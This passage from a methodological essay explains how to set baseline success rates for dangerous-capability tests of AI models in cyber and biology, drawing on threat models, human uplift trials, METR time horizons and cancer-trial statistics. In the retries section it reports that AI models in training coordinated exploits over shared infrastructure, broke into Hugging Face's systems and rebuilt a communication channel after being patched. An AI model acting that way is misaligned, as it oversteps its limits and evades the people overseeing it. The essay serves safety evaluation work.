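The share h covers everything an attacker needs besides the model. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists money, materials, equipment and access. These matter a great deal in biology. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a laboratory experiment with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found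 no significant effect on whether people completed the multi-step work itself. If a trial in the capability test consists of writing a protocol, h may be very small. In hacking, where the whole operation can take place online, it may be close to 1.

The share of successes that cause harm also differs between attackers, which makes averages misleading. Suppose that 10 of the 100 attackers are well equipped, make 410 attempts each and cause harm with 20% of their successes, while the other 90 make 10 attempts each and never cause harm. The averages are still 50 attempts and 2%, but the baseline that keeps harm to 0.01 events a year is now about 1 in 82,000. The evaluator has to multiply the factors separately for each kind of attacker and add the results.

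A and N also change as the model improves. In the scenarios that Murray and colleagues studied, AI could increase the number of attackers and attempts as well as the chance of success, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase in risk in every scenario. If a new model doubled both the number of attackers and the attempts each one made, the baseline of 1 in 10,000 should have been 1 in 40,000. Counts from before the model's release therefore tend to give a baseline that is too lenient.

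Murray and colleagues do not factor in the chance that an attacker gets past the model's safeguards, because determined attackers can currently get around most safeguards. Including it would raise p0 tenfold if safeguards stopped nine attackers in ten. For a capability threshold, including it would also be circular, because the baseline would rely on safeguards when the test exists to decide whether the model needs stronger ones.

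### How risk models supply the factors

Hardly anyone has data on harm caused with AI. Any baseline derived from tolerable harm therefore depends on estimates. 

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) obtains its estimates through expert elicitation, which means asking specialists for numbers under a fixed procedure, not eliciting abilities from a model. The method multiplies how often attackers start a chain of events by the probability that they complete it and by the harm that results. Murray and colleagues apply it to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They start with a model's benchmark results and calculate the expected damage in dollars per year. Deriving p0 reverses this calculation, starting with the tolerable harm and working back to a success rate.

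Murray and colleagues' count of ransomware gangs shows how many assumptions a single factor can contain. They began with about 700 affiliates, a guess based on the size of one well-documented group. They assumed that about 200 were organised gangs of ten, that 80 of those attacked firms of the relevant size, that 32 both encrypted and stole data, and that about ten broke in by exploiting a software flaw. Lower shares at these steps gave one gang, and higher shares gave forty. At 75 to 500 attempts per gang, the total ranges from 75 to 20,000 attempts a year. The baseline would then vary about 270-fold, although the number of gangs and the attempts per gang are unlikely to both be at their lowest or both at their highest.

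To estimate how AI would affect this scenario, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, nine of whom agreed to take part. The experts made estimates alone, discussed them, and then revised them. They disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement over quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Part of this difference may arise only because a probability can't exceed 1, while the number of attackers has no such limit. The disagreement still makes a baseline derived from tolerable harm less certain, because the calculation divides by two of these quantities.

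The team used a language model to simulate five experts for the other eight scenarios. On the ransomware scenario, which both human and simulated experts estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their quantities were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large as the simulated experts' estimate. An evaluator who took A and N from the simulated experts would get a higher baseline and clear more models. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

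In a pilot study reported in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) told experts that a cybercrime group had a 25% chance of developing and deploying malware without AI. The experts then estimated the chance if the group had a model that could solve a given task from Cybench, a collection of hacking puzzles. They disagreed about the hardest task, which took the fastest human team five and a half hours, giving final estimates of 38%, 38%, 70%, 70% and 75%.

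The experts' estimates split exactly by discussion group. The three experts in one group thought a model that could solve such puzzles would help many criminals a lot, because their skills are limited. The two in the other thought that real malware development is messier than any isolated puzzle and that few criminals know how to use a model well. Because the experts talked only within their own group, their five estimates are closer to two independent opinions than to five. The added chance of success is 13 percentage points in one opinion and 45 to 50 in the other, so a baseline that depended on it would vary by a factor of three or four.

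In the pilot, some experts asked whether the model could solve the task once or consistently, and in one attempt or several. Murray and colleagues noticed that people were answering with different assumptions. An estimate of harm from a model that "can solve" a task does not help to set p0 until someone specifies how often the model solves it.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to turn verbal descriptions of risk into usable thresholds. These are diagrams of linked probabilities that analysts can update as evidence arrives, and Murray and colleagues already use them. They are useful here mainly because they carry a range for each factor through to the result. Suppose that A, N and h could each be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, and that the errors are independent. The baseline of 1 in 10,000 could then be wrong by a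 factor of about 54, which gives a range from roughly 1 in 185 to 1 in 540,000. Someone still has to choose a point in that range.

### When retries help an attacker

The formulas for attempts and budgets assume that an attacker who fails can try again with the same chance of success. Irregular argues that this assumption fits criminals who attack many systems at once and care little which ones they break into. Their failed attempts often leave the target unchanged, and defenders have to pick them out from a great deal of harmless traffic. The assumption fits much less well when a skilled group attacks one well-defended system, because a failure may alert the defenders, close the route for good or have political consequences. Such a group needs a high chance of success within a few attempts.

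The attempts formula can allow for this. Suppose that each failure has a probability d of ending the campaign, and that the attacker otherwise continues until something works. The overall chance of success is p/(p + (1 − p)d), and setting it equal to P gives

p0 = Pd / (1 − P + Pd)

With a tolerated probability of 10%, the baseline is 10% if a failure always ends the campaign, 5.3% if it ends the campaign half the time, and 1.1% if it does so one time in ten. In the last case, the attacker can expect about ten attempts, and the baseline is close to the 1.0% in the table for exactly ten.

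Detection does not always end a campaign. According to CSIS, OpenAI discovered that models in training were using shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits, some weeks before its models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI patched the immediate flaws and resumed training, but within days the models had rebuilt their communication channel. An evaluator who sets d to 1 because defenders would notice the first failure is also assuming that they would respond well enough to end the campaign.

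Attempts may also succeed or fail together. If a model can always break into one system in ten and never the rest, ten attempts on one randomly chosen system have a 10% chance of success, not the 65% chance that ten independent attempts would have. This correlation lowers the risk to a particular target, but an attacker who tries ten different systems still has a 65% chance of breaking into at least one.

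For a given average rate, such correlation can only lower the chance of at least one success, so assuming independence is cautious when N attempts share a target. The assumption is not cautious when the evaluator counts trials, because correlated failures make a model look weaker than it is. An evaluator can therefore reasonably assume independence when deriving p0 and drop the assumption when analysing the results.

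Learning from failure has the opposite effect. An attacker whose chance of success starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point with each attempt has a 43% chance of succeeding within ten attempts, compared with 10% if the chance stayed at 1%. The whole campaign then counts as one trial, as it does for an expert who adapts each probe to the last reply.

Retries also help little if an attacker cannot tell which attempt worked. Anthropic tested its models on creative biology questions, which it used as a weak proxy for the ability to develop new biological weapons. Claude Opus 4 had a mean score of 0.45 and Claude Sonnet 4 had 0.37. Taking the best of 30 answers to each question raised the scores to 0.81 and 0.74. Anthropic considered the mean the more faithful measure because the answers are hard to check and an adversary would not know which of the 30 was correct.

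An attacker who has to pick one answer blindly succeeds at the per-trial rate however many answers the model produces, so N is effectively 1 and p0 equals P. This rarely applies in hacking, because the attacker can see whether an exploit opened the system. In biology, checking an answer may take materials and laboratory work, and that cost belongs in the budget formula. If the attacker has $10,000, each run costs $3.81 and each check costs $1,000, the baseline is about 10%, compared with 0.04% if checking were free.

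The mean score can still understate what an attacker gets from thirty answers. If the model gives the correct answer 45% of the time and its wrong answers vary, the correct answer will usually be the most common of the thirty, and an attacker can find it by counting. This works only for questions with short answers that are easy to compare, and it fails where the model keeps making the same mistake. An evaluator can check for this effect by reporting the score of the most common answer alongside the mean and best scores.

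## Deriving the baseline from human, control-group and earlier-model results

An evaluator can set p0 to a reference success rate on the same tasks, instead of estimating how many attackers there are and how often they would try. That rate can come from experts, novices without AI, an earlier model that the developer judged acceptable, or random guessing, and each choice supports a different claim.

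| Reference point | What a result above it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | The model does these tasks better than people an attacker might otherwise have to recruit | Whether a novice could make use of its help |
| Novices without AI | Novices achieve more with the model than without it | Whether what they could already do was tolerable |
| An earlier, accepted model | The new model adds to a risk the developer has already accepted | Whether the developer was right to accept it |
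| Guessing or grader error | The model has some ability | Whether that ability is enough to matter |

### Experts

The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, has 279 questions on laboratory methods and troubleshooting failed experiments. In the version that Anthropic used in May 2025, a model had to select every correct statement and no incorrect one to score on a question. Experts averaged 22.1%. Anthropic counted the threshold as reached if a well-elicited model matched or exceeded that figure, so p0 was 22.1%. Like the 20% threshold for the deduplication task, this one includes no allowance for chance. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model, had already passed it, so Anthropic considered the test saturated.

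The 22.1% applies only to that set of questions and that scoring rule. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) leaves out the 172 questions that need images and gives an expert score of 21.1% on the remaining 107. The difference is small here, but a model's text-only score still has to be compared with the text-only baseline. Giving partial credit for each correct statement would raise everyone's score and make 22.1% useless as a baseline.

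An expert average also hides differences between experts. If half of them score 10% and the other half 34%, the average is 22%, but an attacker who could choose would recruit from the better half.

Anthropic also used 33 questions about biological weapons, written by staff at the consultancy Deloitte. Novices with science degrees, people with degrees in the subject and experts with doctorates in it answered them in the summer of 2024. One rule for this set is that the model must beat the experts on at least 27 questions, or 82%. This is the share of questions on which the model must do better than the experts, not a baseline success rate, and a model exactly as good as the experts would beat them on about half. If the questions are independent and there are no ties, such a model would reach 27 about once in 6,000 tests, a model that beats the experts on two questions in three would reach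 it 4% of the time, and a model would need to beat them on 80% of questions to have an even chance.

Both rules use experts as the reference point, but the virology threshold equals the experts' performance, while the 27-question threshold is far above it. Crossing the higher threshold is strong evidence that a model knows more than the experts. Falling just short of it is only weak evidence against this, because 26 wins are consistent with a win rate of almost 90%.

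Experts and models rarely work under the same conditions, so any comparison between them is open to dispute. Anthropic gave its models ten worked examples before the virology questions, and it gives models search and research tools for knowledge tests in general. Equal conditions matter if the test is meant to show that the model knows more than the experts. For a safety policy, the help an attacker could get from each matters more, so the model should have the tools an attacker could give it, and the experts should have the time and tools they would use at work.

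Where the conditions fall short of this, the evaluator can still say whether the baseline is likely to be too high or too low. For example, experts who had too little time score too low, which lowers p0. A lower p0 is cautious in a rule-out test because it makes the model harder to clear, but it makes a false alarm more likely in a rule-in test.

### Novices without AI

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the 153-participant laboratory experiment that CSIS cites. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, people with minimal laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.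 The main outcome was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles.

Five of the 76 people in the internet-only group (6.6%) completed the sequence, compared with four of the 77 who had models (5.2%). Participants could attempt each task as often as they liked, so the 6.6% is a success rate per person over eight weeks, and an evaluator can't compare it with a model's success rate per attempt.

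To turn a control group's success rate c into a baseline, the evaluator also needs the largest tolerable increase, u. The baseline for people using the model is then

p0 = u × c

In its threat analysis, Anthropic considered an uplift of up to 2.8 times acceptable and judged that five times or more would create significant additional risk. If u is 2.8 and c is 6.6%, p0 is 18%. But the 6.6% comes from five successes among 76 people, which are consistent with a true rate from 2.2% to 14.7% (95% interval). That range would put p0 between 6% and 41%.

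Guessing the control rate would have been worse. When they planned the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the internet-only group would finish, and a separate panel of specialists and practised forecasters predicted 12.0%. Those figures give baselines of 53% and 34%, and the first would allow an eightfold increase over the rate the trial found. The planners erred in the other direction on one task, expecting growing cells to be difficult when 55% of the internet-only group managed it.

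The low completion rate also weakened the comparison between the groups. Hong and colleagues had recruited enough people for 90% power under their assumptions. At the rate they observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a rise to 17%. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the models had no effect. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Its upper end is just below 2.8, which is mildly reassuring about models from mid-2025, but the interval is based on nine successes in total.

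Earlier steps gave more data. The group with models was ahead on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Among participants who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with models grew cells successfully, compared with 63% of those without. An evaluator who defines success as completing an intermediate step can estimate the control rate more precisely, but completing that step is further from being able to cause harm.

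Anthropic has run a smaller trial of its own, in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group scored 25% on average, plus or minus 13 percentage points, and the group using Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, an uplift of 2.5 times. No model could have reached the fivefold line against that control score, because a perfect score would be only four times as high. The uplift also depends heavily on the control group's true average. It would be 5.3 times if that average were 12%, the bottom of the margin, and 1.7 times if it were 38%, the top. Anthropic concluded that 2.5 was too close to 2.8 to rule out the need for stronger safeguards.

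The laboratory trial is also relevant to expert baselines, because it suggests that a model can match experts on test questions without being much use to a novice. Hong and colleagues chose the models partly for their results on the virology test, and one of them, Claude Opus 4, had already beaten the experts' average. They suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Gekker and colleagues argue that a threshold needs a reason why reaching it makes the threat more likely, and a score on expert-written questions does not provide one by itself.

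This is a good reason not to use an expert baseline to show that a model has a capability. It matters less when a test is meant to rule a capability out, as Anthropic says most of its tests are, because a model that can't answer the questions is less likely to be able to guide the work. The trial also provides little evidence about more skilled users. Participants had four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with access to models never uploaded an image for analysis. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

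### An earlier model

A developer that has released a model without serious harm can ask whether the next one is more capable. Anthropic partly relied on this comparison for Claude Sonnet 4. Deloitte's specialists found that it performed much like Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had released with its ordinary safeguards. In the planning trial, Sonnet 4's uplift was 1.7 times, compared with 1.5 times for Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic decided that Sonnet 4 had not improved enough to need stronger protections.

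An earlier model is the easiest reference point to measure well. The evaluator can run it hundreds of times with the same tools and grading as the new model, which is impractical with people. But the comparison relies on the earlier judgment that the older model was safe enough. If that model was already dangerous and nobody had yet misused it, a new model with the same success rate is dangerous too.

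The baseline can also rise with every release. Suppose a developer accepts any new model that is not significantly better than the last one at the 5% level, and three successive models solve 5, 10 and 17 of 50 tasks. An exact test gives a p-value (the probability of a gap at least this large if the two models were equally good) of 13% for the first step and 9% for the second, so the developer accepts both new models. Comparing the third model directly with the first gives a p-value of 0.4%. The developer has accepted a more than threefold increase, although neither step was significant.

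The remedy is to keep the reference point fixed. In its tests for chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic measures success against what people could have achieved with the tools available in 2023, so the baseline doesn't rise with each new Claude model. It would also help to reverse the burden of proof, so that a new model passes only if the data show that it exceeds the fixed reference by no more than a stated margin.

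Comparing a new model with a fixed reference point, such as the tools of 2023, overstates what the model adds, because an attacker today can also use other companies' models. Comparing it with everything now available has a worse flaw, because every developer could cite the others' models and the baseline would rise across the whole industry. An evaluator can report both comparisons, but the fixed one is the safer basis for a threshold.

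### Guessing and grader error

The lowest sensible baseline is the score of a model with no relevant ability. On questions with four options and one right answer, guessing gets 25%, and a model needs at least 19 correct answers out of 50 to show that it is doing better. If a model has to identify exactly which of five statements are correct, and any combination could be right, guessing succeeds about 3% of the time.

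For an open-ended task such as breaking into a server, the guessing rate is practically zero. Cancer researchers face the same situation with tumours that almost never shrink without treatment. PharmaTimes' *Why cancer study designs fail* explains that these researchers set the bar slightly above zero, typically at 5% or 10%. Passing such a bar shows only that a drug has some effect or, in a capability test, that the model can sometimes do the task.

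Grader error can matter even when guessing does not. If a grader wrongly accepts a share f of failed runs and wrongly rejects a share m of successful ones, a true baseline of p0 corresponds to a measured rate of

p0(1 − m) + (1 − p0)f

With a baseline of 1%, f at 2% and m at 5%, the expected measured rate is 2.9%. A model with no ability would have a measured rate of 2%, so an evaluator who compared measured results with the original 1% would be unlikely to conclude that the model is below the baseline. Using 2.9% as the baseline corrects the mistake, but telling 2% from 2.9% takes well over a thousand trials. Having someone check every apparent success by hand usually takes less work and brings f close to zero.

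### When the baseline is itself an estimate

A baseline derived from a policy limit is a fixed number, whereas a baseline measured on people is an estimate with its own sampling error. Suppose a model solves 17 of 50 tasks and experts solved 11 of 50. If the evaluator treats the experts' 22% as exact, the standard error is

√(0.22 × 0.78 / 50) = 5.9 percentage points

The model's 34% is 12 points higher, or about 2.0 standard errors. But the experts might have solved 8 or 15 tasks on another occasion. Pooling both samples gives an overall rate of 28%, and the standard error of the difference is

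√(0.28 × 0.72 × (1/50 + 1/50)) = 9.0 percentage points

The gap is now only about 1.3 standard errors. Exact tests show the same pattern. If the true baseline is 22%, the probability of 17 or more successes is 3.5%, so the model passes the rule-in test. Fisher's exact test, which compares the two samples directly, gives a p-value of 13.3%, so by that test the model does not pass.

A third method also uses a fixed baseline but sets it at one limit of the confidence interval for the experts' success rate. Eleven successes in 50 give a 95% confidence interval of 11.5% to 36.0%. A rule-in test would use the upper limit as p0, and a rule-out test would use the lower limit.

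| How the evaluator treats the experts' 11 of 50 | Successes in 50 needed to rule the model in | Most successes in 50 that still rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| 22% is exact | 17 | 5 |
| Direct comparison of the two samples | 20 | 4 |
| Edge of the experts' interval | 25 | 1 |

The direct comparison is usually best, because the interval method assumes an unlucky result for the experts and then adds a separate allowance for the model's luck. But the interval method lets a developer publish 36% or 11.5% as a fixed line before testing the model.

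More runs of the model help only up to a point. Even if thousands of runs established its rate as exactly 34%, the gap would still be only about 2.0 standard errors, because all the remaining uncertainty would come from the experts' 50 attempts. Model runs cost much less than experts' time, so evaluators are likely to measure the model's score far more precisely than the baseline.

If the experts and the model attempted the same 50 tasks, comparing their results task by task may also be more informative than comparing totals. Suppose the model solved all 11 tasks that the experts solved, plus six others. If the two were equally good, the chance that the model would be the one to solve all six tasks on which they differed is 1.6%. If they had instead solved entirely different tasks, the chance of a split of at least 17 to 11 in the model's favour, again assuming they were equally good, would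 be 17%. Readers can't check this if the evaluator publishes only the two totals.

### What cancer trials show about borrowed baselines

Cancer researchers have dealt with this problem for decades in single-arm phase II trials, where every patient receives the new drug and the share who respond is compared with a baseline rate, p0, taken from earlier patients. The method was at first close to a rule-out test. *A Review of Perspectives on the Use of Randomization* (Grayling, Dimairo and colleagues, 2019) describes a 1961 design in which, if none of 14 patients responded, researchers could conclude with 95% confidence that the drug's true response rate was below 20%. Once more effective drugs existed, researchers wanted evidence that a new one could exceed a set rate, so the usual trial became a rule-in test.

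Phase II trials often gave no good reason for their baseline success rate. *Setting the bar in phase II trials* (Vickers, Ballen and Scher, 2007) reviewed 134 trials from two leading journals and found that 70 needed historical data to set the baseline rate, p0. Of those 70, 46% did not cite a source for the data, and only 13% clearly gave a single historical estimate as the reason for their baseline. None of the trials adjusted statistically for sampling error in the historical rate or for differences between the earlier patients and the new ones.

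Researchers declared the drug active in 82% of the trials that did not cite their data properly, compared with 33% of the rest. Baselines that were too low would produce this pattern, but the pattern does not prove that they were, since careless trials may differ in other ways.

Reporting was still poor a decade later. *Two-stage single-arm trials are rarely reported adequately* (Grayling and Mander, 2020) examined 425 trials published between 2013 and 2017. Of these, 89% stated p0 but only 18% justified it, and barely half of those justifications included a citation.

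Even a cited baseline can involve a lot of choice. *BUDS* (Irlmeier, Jin and Ye, 2026) describes a brain cancer trial that assumed a response rate of 10% when similar treatments had produced rates from 5.4% to 13%. If the true baseline rate (p0) is 15% and a trial assumes 10%, one standard design approves a useless drug 41% of the time instead of the intended 10%. The paper proposes stating a plausible range for p0 and controlling this error rate at the upper end of the range. The lower end is the cautious choice in a capability test meant to clear a model.

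Setting the historical rate too high causes the opposite error, which is missing a real improvement. *Evaluation by simulation of clinical trial designs for evaluation of treatment* covers trials during outbreaks of viral haemorrhagic fever. When researchers assumed that 50% of untreated patients would survive but the true figure was 35%, single-arm trials detected a real 20-point improvement only 11–12% of the time, compared with 88–89% for trials with their own control group.

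Eichler, Bloechl-Daum and colleagues (2016), in *Threshold-crossing*, calculated how many more patients a trial needs to allow for uncertainty in p0. In their example, a trial with its own control group needs about 800 patients. A single-arm trial that treats the historical average as exact needs only 200, but it can produce far too many false positives if the historical group was small. Using the upper confidence limit from about 1,000 earlier patients fixes this but raises the requirement to 400. Few capability tests have a human comparison group of close to 1,000 people.

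A large historical control group doesn't correct for changes over time. If patients now do better on the old treatment than before, a useless new drug can appear to work. In a simulation that Grayling and colleagues cite, modest shifts in patient selection made false positives two to four times as common in single-arm trials, while randomised trials needed two to four times as many patients as single-arm ones. They also found that 73% of recent single-arm trials reached a positive conclusion, compared with 28% of randomised trials, though the two kinds of trial may have tested different sorts of drug.

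Some researchers defend single-arm trials, blaming problems with them on poor planning rather than the design. Grayling and colleagues note that of 31 cancer drugs approved without a randomised trial between 1973 and 2006, 30 kept their full approval. Another review they cite found that randomising in phase II did not make success in phase III more likely. A borrowed baseline can evidently work when the historical data are good and the effect is large. It is harder to use when a model scores only slightly above or below the people it is compared with.

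Grayling and colleagues report the worry that researchers who want a drug to look good will set the historical rate too low, whereas a developer that wants to clear a model gains from a baseline that is too high. Such a baseline could come from unusually strong experts or from a control group with better tools than most attackers have.

Medical researchers usually protect against a stale baseline by running a control group at the same time as the treatment group. AI evaluators who use an earlier model as the reference point can do the same for little more than the price of the extra runs. Running a human control group may take months, and it becomes harder as AI spreads. Hong and colleagues had to block AI tools on both devices and the network, and four of the 76 people in the internet-only group still reported using them occasionally.

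## Round-number baselines and safety margins

An evaluator who has neither a limit on tolerable harm nor a comparison group can still pick a round number, usually 10%, 50% or 80%. These rates mainly describe what a model can do, and none began as a judgement about what success rate would be dangerous. Whichever rate the evaluator chooses may also need a safety margin, because attackers may succeed more often than the evaluator's tests suggest.

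### What can be said for each number

Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* suggests plotting a model's success rate against task difficulty and finding the difficulty at which the curve crosses a preset rate, such as 10%. Irregular calls this an intuitive marker of where the model has a "reasonable" ability, and notes that the chosen rate defines what counts as reasonable. It leaves it to threat modelling to determine whether that ability is dangerous. A 10% baseline suits tasks that an attacker can repeat about ten times and check with little effort, but it is too high if the attacker can make hundreds of attempts.

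The case for 50% comes from measurement. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the time horizon that METR now reports. They timed skilled people on software and research tasks, ran models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve to each model's results:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's 50% horizon. The 50% level comes from item response theory, a method for analysing exams that sets a person's ability equal to the difficulty of a question they have a 50% chance of answering correctly.

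A rate near the middle of the curve is also easier to measure than one near the top. One of the method's main authors wrote in a note on its limitations for METR (2026) that a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

A model with a 50% average success rate can have very different success rates on individual tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 has a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

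An 80% baseline is used to represent reliability, which matters when an AI agent must work without anyone to correct it. Kwa and colleagues calculated 80% horizons to check that the trend did not depend on the choice of 50%, and found almost the same doubling time, 204 days compared with 207 days at 50%. The METR note calls the 80% figure "kind of an afterthought" and says that some tasks need a success rate of at least 98% to be worth automating.

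Yet the people in the study fell short of 80% on the two sets of longer tasks, succeeding in 286 of 558 attempts (51%), although METR says they often failed for irrelevant reasons. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* replaces the fixed rate with human reliability and looks for the longest tasks on which a model is more reliable than people. The length of these tasks doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. Human failures unrelated to difficulty would make people look less reliable and models look closer to overtaking them.

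For cyberattacks, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose stronger safeguards once a model's success rate on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network is distinguishable from zero. They prefer this to a specific threshold such as 5%, which a developer could dispute. The success rate counts as distinguishable from zero if its lower Clopper–Pearson limit is above zero. A single success is enough for that, so the implied baseline depends on the number of trials.

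Anterola and colleagues also list Claude Opus 4.5's success rate as below 5% because it failed all 15 attempts, but 15 failures are consistent with a rate of up to 18%.

### One model at 50% and 80%

On METR's original task suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% time horizon of 27 minutes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that the 50% figure was the highest ever recorded, while the 80% figure was about the same as for older models. Whether these results count as a record or as hardly any progress therefore depends on which success rate is used as the baseline.

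Suppose a policy covers tasks that take a person two hours. The curve through METR's two readings puts the model's success rate on such tasks at about 63%, which is above a 50% baseline and below an 80% one. The curve would reach 10% at tasks of about 206 hours. The longest task in the original suite took about 30 hours, so the suite cannot show at what task length the model's success rate would drop to 10%.

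The two estimates are less precise than they look. The 95% interval for the 50% horizon runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR also derives both horizons from one two-parameter curve, so better results on long tasks can flatten the curve and lower the 80% horizon. In a later analysis of its modelling choices, METR (2026) suggested that 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% longer, and could not rule out an increase of up to 50%. Even a 50% increase would raise Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon to only about 40 minutes. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits a different statistical model and claims a much larger error, of an order of magnitude.

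Later models have much longer time horizons. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

### From a dangerous rate to a tested rate

An evaluator might decide that a model would be dangerous if attackers succeeded with it in 20% of attempts, which is the rate of concern, R. The baseline, p0, applies to the evaluator's own trials, where the success rate may differ. If attackers could get up to twice the evaluator's success rate through better elicitation, a model that scores 10% in the test could reach 20% when attackers use it, so the baseline should be 10%.

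Two other gaps work the same way: the test task may be easier or harder than the real one, and later tools may improve the model. With a factor for each gap, the baseline is

p0 = R / (E × T × G)

E is the success rate an attacker could reach through better elicitation divided by the evaluator's success rate. T is the success rate on the real task divided by the rate on the test task. G is the expected improvement from later tools.

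The elicitation factor, E, depends partly on how much an attacker can spend. Anterola and colleagues cite tests on the simulated network in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. If an attacker can spend ten times as much as the evaluator, E might therefore need to include a factor of about 1.6 for budget alone.

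Differences between competent test set-ups can be smaller. When METR (2026) moved its tests from one software system to another, it compared five models on the same tasks. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher on the old system, where o3's horizon was 94 minutes, compared with 78 on the new one. But METR built or chose both systems, so the comparison is weak evidence of what a determined attacker could add. An open-weight model also needs a larger E than one that people can use only through the developer's service. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can retrain it or build it into their own tools, as Anterola and colleagues point out.

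The task factor, T, can be above or below 1. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when graders judge the whole result instead of using an automatic score. If a model succeeds half as often on real tasks as on test tasks, T is 0.5, which would cancel a twofold elicitation gap and bring the baseline back to 20%. But an attacker may be able to pick easier targets than the test includes, or step in when the model gets stuck, which would put T above 1.

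The UK AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* suggests concentrating on the easiest dangerous actions and justifying the test tasks with expert judgement or experiments. A model that fails at the easy actions is very unlikely to manage the hard ones. This gives an evaluator who follows the advice some reason to set T below 1, but they should do so only with data on both kinds of task. Without that data, they would be using a guess about realism to justify a higher baseline.

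The improvement factor, G, matters because a model may stay in use long after its test. It is the hardest factor to estimate because nobody can test tools that don't exist yet. Retesting the model when better tools appear would reduce the need to guess, but if the weights are public, the developer cannot withdraw a model that fails the new test.

### When to adjust the odds instead

Dividing the success rate makes sense when something spoils a fixed share of attempts. If faulty software ruins half of the evaluator's runs at random, the measured rate is half the true one, whether the true rate is 2% or 80%.

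Better prompts and tools often work more like extra ability. They help most on tasks where the model is close to success and add little where it already succeeds nearly every time. When they work this way, it is better to adjust the odds, p/(1 − p), because doubling the odds never takes the success rate above 100%. For example, halving the odds of a 20% success rate takes them from 0.25 to 0.125, which is a success rate of 11.1%.

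| Rate of concern | Baseline if attackers could double the success rate | Baseline if attackers could double the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 20% | 10% | 11% |
| 50% | 25% | 33% |
| 80% | 40% | 67% |

The choice hardly matters at low rates but matters a great deal at 80%. An evaluator who doesn't know which kind of gap applies should use the lower baseline in a rule-out test.

The time-horizon formula also works on the odds scale, since multiplying h by a constant multiplies the odds of success on any given task by another constant. A developer can use this to estimate a rough margin for a test meant to cover the models it will release over the next six months. METR's January 2026 analysis found that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that pace, they would grow 2.6-fold in six months. With a curve as steep as Claude Opus 4.5's, the odds of success on a given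 task would rise by a factor of about 1.8, so a developer concerned about a 20% success rate would set the baseline at 12%. That factor would overstate G for a single model that only gains new tools, because the trend comes from successive models.

### Measuring elicitation on a reference model

An evaluator can measure part of the elicitation gap instead of guessing it. Kaur proposes running the test procedure on a reference model known to have the capability, as a positive control. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedure elicits the capability.

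Suppose the reference model succeeds in 30 of 50 trials with the best known methods and in 15 of 50 with the evaluator's usual procedure. The estimated ratio between the two success rates is 2, so a 20% rate of concern again gives a 10% baseline. But the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 1.2 to 3.2, and a ratio of 3.2 would lower the baseline to 6.2%. Attackers may also later find better methods than the best ones known now.

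The procedure also needs a check on a model that lacks the capability. Kaur gives the example of a red-team campaign that succeeds 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. A failed campaign divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. If the campaign instead succeeded 85% of the time against an acceptable model, a failure would divide the odds by only 1.5.

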